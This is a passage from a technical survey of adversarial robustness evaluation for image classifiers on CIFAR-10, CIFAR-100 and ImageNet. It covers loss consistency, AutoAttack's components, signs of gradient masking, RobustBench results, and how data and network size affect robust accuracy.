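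The lowest worst-case cross-entropy, however, is 0.693, which a classifier achieves by giving both classes a probability of exactly one half everywhere. If it instead gives the first class a probability of 0.501 on some images and 0.499 on others, the worst-case cross-entropy rises only to 0.695. But the attacker can then always move to an image where the prediction is wrong, so the robust error is 100%, twice the minimum.

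A capped loss avoids this. Suppose the loss is 0 when the true class leads by at least a set amount, rises steadily to 1 as the lead shrinks to zero, and stays at 1 for every error. With two equally likely classes, near-ties then give a loss of almost 1 on every image, while always predicting one class confidently gives an average loss of 0.5. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* proves that a loss is consistent for every data distribution exactly when a confident guess between two such classes gives a lower average loss than a tie. However, a capped loss has no gradient on images the model gets wrong, which makes it hard to train with.

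Earlier papers reached different conclusions, partly because they addressed different questions. Bao and colleagues (2020) studied calibration, a property of a loss that is checked one input at a time, and identified losses that have it. Awasthi and colleagues (2021) showed that calibration no longer guarantees consistency when an attacker can move between inputs, which contradicts a claim in the earlier paper. They also proved that no continuous loss is consistent without assumptions about the data. This is compatible with the 2023 result for the capped loss above, which is continuous, because Awasthi and colleagues consider restricted families of classifiers, such as linear ones, while the 2023 proof allows any classifier.

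These results give little guidance on which loss to use on CIFAR-10. The counterexample depends on images whose labels are as random as a coin toss, and most photographs in the dataset have a clear label. Real networks also can't represent every possible classifier, and PGD doesn't find the exact worst case.

Consistency concerns classifiers close to the best possible, but in practice people often compare two imperfect models. Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks two classifiers in the same order as their robust error only if, within each class, it takes one value for all correct outputs and one higher value for all errors. These values may differ between classes, but the gap between them must be the same. Cross-entropy, the logit margin, DLR and the hinge loss all fail this condition because they assign different values to different correct outputs.

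Ranking classifiers by cross-entropy can be almost completely wrong. Suppose that for every cat photograph, one classifier gives the wrong output from Robey and colleagues' ten-class example, with a cross-entropy of 0.71, and another gives the correct output, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. The classifier that is always wrong has the lower cross-entropy, and no attack can change either value.

A margin loss can fail in the same way when averaged over images. A classifier that is wrong by 0.01 on 95% of images and right by 10 on the rest has an average margin loss of −0.49. One that is right by 0.1 on every image has a higher average loss, −0.1, so minimizing the average margin loss would select the classifier with 95% error. The proof by Le and colleagues covers both the usual fixed budget for each image and budgets that an attacker can share between images.

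Such examples show what is possible but not how often it happens. Le and colleagues also used their own attack to compare a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other trained networks. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 under every type of budget they tested. They demonstrated more extreme reversals only on single images chosen for the purpose. Still, one such reversal among ordinary trained networks is reason enough to choose between checkpoints by measured robust accuracy instead of adversarial loss.

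## Measuring robustness and detecting false gains

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as on the model. A training method can therefore seem to improve robustness when it has only made one attack less effective. Evaluators guard against this by attacking the model in several ways and counting only the images it classifies correctly under every attack.

### A procedure for testing one model

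1. Fix the norm, the budget and the test images in advance. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack count as failures.
2. Run PGD or Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, then on a margin or DLR loss. At least one of these losses should differ from the one that generated the training examples.
3. Run a targeted attack against every wrong class, or against the nine with the largest logits if the dataset has many classes.
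4. Run an attack that uses no gradients.
5. If the model contains a random step, or one without a useful derivative, design an attack for that step.
6. Check that every adversarial image stays within the budget and the valid pixel range, and classify it again with the unmodified model.
7. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

Step 2 guards against the kind of masking that Gowal and colleagues found in networks trained on margin examples.

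Evaluators can save time by running each new attack only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates this on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The example network classified 46 of them correctly. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy fooled it on 19, and Auto-PGD on DLR fooled it on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images, or 52%, whereas ordinary PGD had left 58%.

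The same network keeps 59.53% accuracy on the full test set under a much stronger attack. The lower figure in the demonstration comes from the small sample, since an estimate from 50 images has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with about 1.5 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000.

### Counting survivors image by image

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on ten images. The model misclassifies image 10 without any attack and gets the other nine right. Three attacks then give these results:

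| Attack | Images fooled | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 60% |
| Targeted margin | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 50% |
| No gradients | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 70% |
| All three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 30% |

An attacker can use a different method on each image, so only images 7, 8 and 9 count as robust. The combined score of 30% is 20 points below the score for the best single attack and half the average of the three. Without the weakest attack, the combined score would be 40%, because no other attack fools the model on image 6.

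The same thing happens with real models. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on one of Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy under each attack was 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. The network classified only 29.35% of the images correctly under all four. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the attacks fooled mostly the same images, and the combined accuracy of 44.04% was 0.24 points below the lowest accuracy under a single attack.

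Adding attacks is fair to a deterministic model, because anyone can check the image each successful attack produces. Extra attacks can only bring the upper bound on robust accuracy closer to the true value. But a comparison between two models is fair only if both are tested with the same attacks.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack. Its settings stay the same for every model, so evaluators can't tune it badly. The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run.

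- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy runs once, without a target. It is the cheapest part, and it was the strongest against models that randomize their computation.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss runs against nine wrong classes. It catches models whose large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, and images on which an untargeted search would pursue the wrong class.
- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, also runs against nine classes, but looks for the smallest change that succeeds. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and the target as flat and moves towards a nearby point on it. It estimates distances much as MALT does, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it.
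- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change only if the model's output moves in the right direction. It catches models whose gradients are missing or misleading.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models, 49 of them deterministic, from 35 papers. For each attack in AutoAttack, the table shows how often that attack alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and the most it fell short of the best attack on any one model.

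| Part | Lower than originally reported | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The attacks had their large shortfalls on different models. The cross-entropy attack left 89.48% accuracy on a network by Pang and colleagues, while both targeted attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. FAB changed no predictions on a discontinuous classifier by Xiao and colleagues (2020), on which Square Attack did best. Square Attack left 71.43% accuracy on a network where targeted DLR left 0.53%. On MNIST, where targeted DLR is often weak, Square Attack was the best attack or tied for best on all nine models.

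All four parts together gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The figure fell by more than ten points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining model, the result was 0.03 points above the published figure, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

Randomized models need a modified test. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to cancel some of the noise. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the boundary that a small random change can undo its success. Of the nine combinations of model and budget they evaluated, seven lost more than ten points.

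### Signs of gradient masking

The following signs suggest that a model's gradients are misleading the attack. None of them proves it, and each has a simple check.

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy differs greatly between losses | Repeat the attack with cross-entropy, a margin and targeted DLR, using the same number of steps |
| A one-step attack fools more images than a many-step attack | Make sure the steps are large enough to cross the budget, and keep the best image found along the way |
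| Accuracy changes when the logits are rescaled | Divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and count the pixel gradients that are exactly zero |
| An attack without gradients beats one with gradients | Run Square Attack, and try adversarial images from a similar model |
| Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets longer | Add steps and restarts until the figure stops changing |
| Accuracy stays high at a huge budget | Raise the budget until the attack must succeed |

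Measured robust accuracy normally differs slightly between attack losses. On the eight most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.9 points lower with targeted DLR than with cross-entropy. On six other networks the gap was more than 20 points, and all six were 23 to 40 points less robust than their papers had reported.

A small gap does not prove that a model is robust, however. One network had a published accuracy of 32.32% because its original evaluation used a weak attack. Croce and Hein reduced that accuracy to 8.16% with cross-entropy and 1.13% with targeted DLR.

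A many-step attack searches the same set of images as a one-step attack, so it should succeed at least as often. If it doesn't, the settings may be wrong. For example, ten steps of 0.5/255 can move a pixel by only 5/255 of an 8/255 budget, while a one-step attack uses all of it. If the one-step attack still succeeds more often after the step size is corrected, the gradients near the image are probably unreliable. The opposite pattern, with very high accuracy against one step and almost none against many, is the label leaking or catastrophic overfitting described earlier.

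Rescaling the logits is the test that exposed the failed cross-entropy attack on the defence by Atzmon and colleagues.

Square Attack is normally much weaker than a good gradient attack. On the same eight robust networks, it left accuracy 7 to 10 points above the combined AutoAttack score. If a CIFAR-10 model has lower accuracy under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks, that is therefore a strong sign of a false gain. On MNIST, this result is common even among adversarially trained networks, so it is weaker evidence.

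*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework that automates this kind of screening, uses a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between attacks with and without gradients. If that means 15 percentage points of accuracy, it is too lenient to use alone. It would have missed Xiao and colleagues' classifier, where Square Attack reduced accuracy by only 12 points more than targeted DLR did, even though almost none of the classifier's robustness was real.

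The budget test can use an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey square. A deterministic classifier must give that square a single label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, can't exceed 10%. If accuracy is still 40% after an attack with this budget, the attack has failed.

### The MART network that lost ten points

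The network mentioned at the beginning, which scored 71.08% against 20 steps of PGD but only 60.63% against a stronger suite, is a clear example of a false gain. Gowal and colleagues had trained it with MART, using a large architecture, WRN-70-16, and additional images collected from the web. (The two numbers in such a name are the network's depth and its width multiplier.)

All three attacks in the suite use gradients, so the masking was moderate and better gradient attacks could overcome it.

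Accuracy normally drops somewhat when the attack gets stronger. A smaller network with ordinary adversarial training and the same additional images lost 3.1 points when the attack changed from 40 steps of PGD on the margin to the suite. The MART network lost 10.5 points, but its weaker attack was different, so the two drops are only roughly comparable.

The error was large enough to reverse a ranking. Gowal and colleagues' best network, which had the same architecture but used TRADES, scored 65.88% against AutoAttack. The MART network's 71.08% made it look about five points better, but under strong attacks it was about five points worse. No network on RobustBench reached 71% robust accuracy until 2023.

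MART can improve robustness in some settings. In a controlled comparison on WRN-28-10 without additional images, it beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.1 points under the full attack suite, about the same gain as TRADES. With additional images, it was 0.2 points worse than ordinary adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues advise using strong attacks on the validation images for early stopping as well.

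### When AutoAttack is not enough

Researchers design new defences to do well on a fixed test, and these defences may defeat its particular attacks without being robust. RobustBench therefore lists both the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy, which is lower if someone has found a better attack.

Croce and colleagues also generally require the models they accept to have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, give the same output every time, and classify without running an optimization procedure. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. An evaluator can't rely on standard AutoAttack to test such models.

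Three networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table show how much a specific attack can change the measured robustness. The first two use MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their average. The third adds a neural ODE, a layer defined by a differential equation.

| Network | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best known attack |
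|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE on WRN-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three modifications appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack but left the network less robust than the original under the best known attack. For MeanSparse, the successful attack used the real network in the forward pass but replaced the derivative of the added operation with that of a smoother function. For the neural ODE, the attacker combined AutoAttack with adversarial images crafted on the original network. Evaluators can use this combination to test any defence built on an existing model.

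Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their discontinuous classifier. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack combined with one restart of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered it to 7.40%.

AutoAttack can also be very accurate. For a few networks, researchers have proved a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the true value must lie between that bound and the accuracy under AutoAttack. For one MNIST network at a perturbation budget of 0.3, the lower bound is 93.32% and the accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. For a small CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, the figures are 32.24% and 32.64%. These cases are favourable because training for provable robustness tends to produce networks that are easy to analyse.

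### Current robust accuracies

RobustBench's leaderboards have hardly changed since 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024, and in June 2026 *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the best known accuracies from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards as of April 2026, and Bunzel's AutoAttack figure for ImageNet. All budgets are L-infinity.

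| Dataset and budget | Network (parameters) | Additional images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 (366 million) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-34-20 (186 million) | none listed | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 (267 million) | 50 million synthetic | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-34-10 (46 million) | none listed | 65.93% | 32.52% |
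| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse (about 200 million) | not stated | 78.80% | 62.12% |

RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data, so it lists the leading CIFAR-10 network as using none. Readers comparing training methods need to check the notes beside each entry.

The ImageNet figure is probably too high, because Bunzel uses raw AutoAttack scores, and better attacks lowered the score of every MeanSparse network in the CIFAR tables by 2.2 to 3.1 points. In mid-2024, the best ImageNet network without MeanSparse scored 59.56%, and an early version of MeanSparse raised that to 59.64%. RobustBench evaluates ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, so the difference was four images.

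*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which is not in Bunzel's list, reports beating the previous L-infinity record on ImageNet by 11.4 points under AutoAttack. It used ViT-g, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned images. If the previous record was the 59.56% above, the new figure would be about 71%.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet had already risen quickly. Croce and Hein measured 27.6% for a ResNet-50 in 2020, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reached 50.2% with small models and 56.3% with large ones by improving the architecture and training procedure.

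Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained ones. Bunzel compared networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The accuracies of the ordinary networks come from published papers and model collections with varying training procedures, and the CIFAR-100 average covers only ten networks. Reports of a new training loss should give both clean and robust accuracy, since a method can gain robustness simply by giving up more clean accuracy.

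### Data, scale and the training loss

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 29.7 points, from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 73.71%. The best network with the same architecture (WRN-34-10) and no additional images reaches 58.04%, so about 14 points of the rise needed neither more images nor a larger network. The other 15.7 points came with a larger network trained on additional images.

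Doing ordinary adversarial training better accounts for about half of the 14 points. Like Mądry and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues used cross-entropy for both the attack and the update in their baseline, which reached 50.80% on a smaller network. Early stopping probably explains much of this improvement, since overfitting makes networks much less robust.

The remaining seven points or so come from a mixture of new losses, weight averaging, stronger data augmentation and other changes. The leaderboard doesn't show how much each contributed, so the table uses experiments by Gowal and colleagues, who changed one thing at a time. It gives the effect of each change on WRN-28-10, in percentage points.

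| Change | Without additional images | With 500,000 additional images |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the images | +7.6 | – |
| Averaging the weights | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| TRADES instead of ordinary training | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| A smoother activation function (SiLU) | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Giving the additional images more weight | – | +0.9 |
| Selecting them with a better classifier | – | +0.7 |

Adding images helped more than all the other changes in the first column combined. Changing the loss to TRADES added about one point, no more than averaging the weights or choosing a different activation function did.

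The effect of network size depends on the amount of data. With additional images and the other improvements, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 62.80% to 65.88%. Without additional images, going from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16 raised it by only 0.3 points, although the increase in size was also smaller.

Adding more training images doesn't always improve robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues ranked web images by how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier recognized them. Expanding the set from the top 200,000 to the top 500,000 raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but expanding it to a million lowered accuracy by 0.2, probably because the extra images fit the ten classes less well. Image generators later removed much of this limit. On RobustBench, a WRN-28-10 trained with 100 million synthetic images in 2021 has 63.38% robust accuracy, while one trained with 20 million images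 from a better generator in 2023 has 67.31%. The training procedures also differ, so image quality may not explain the whole gain.

Enough data can make up for a much smaller network. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50% robust accuracy, slightly more than the best network trained without additional images, which has about 16 times as many parameters. A WRN-82-8 trained with 300 million synthetic images scores 0.9 points higher than a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million, despite having less than a third of its parameters.

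RobustBench also contains two fairly close comparisons between losses at this scale. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) changes the KL term in TRADES. Its WRN-28-10 reaches 67.73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.31% for an earlier network with the same architecture and number of synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 39.18% and 38.77%, so each gain is about 0.4 points. In Gowal and colleagues' repeated runs, a single configuration varied with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so two runs could differ by nearly 0.4 points by chance.
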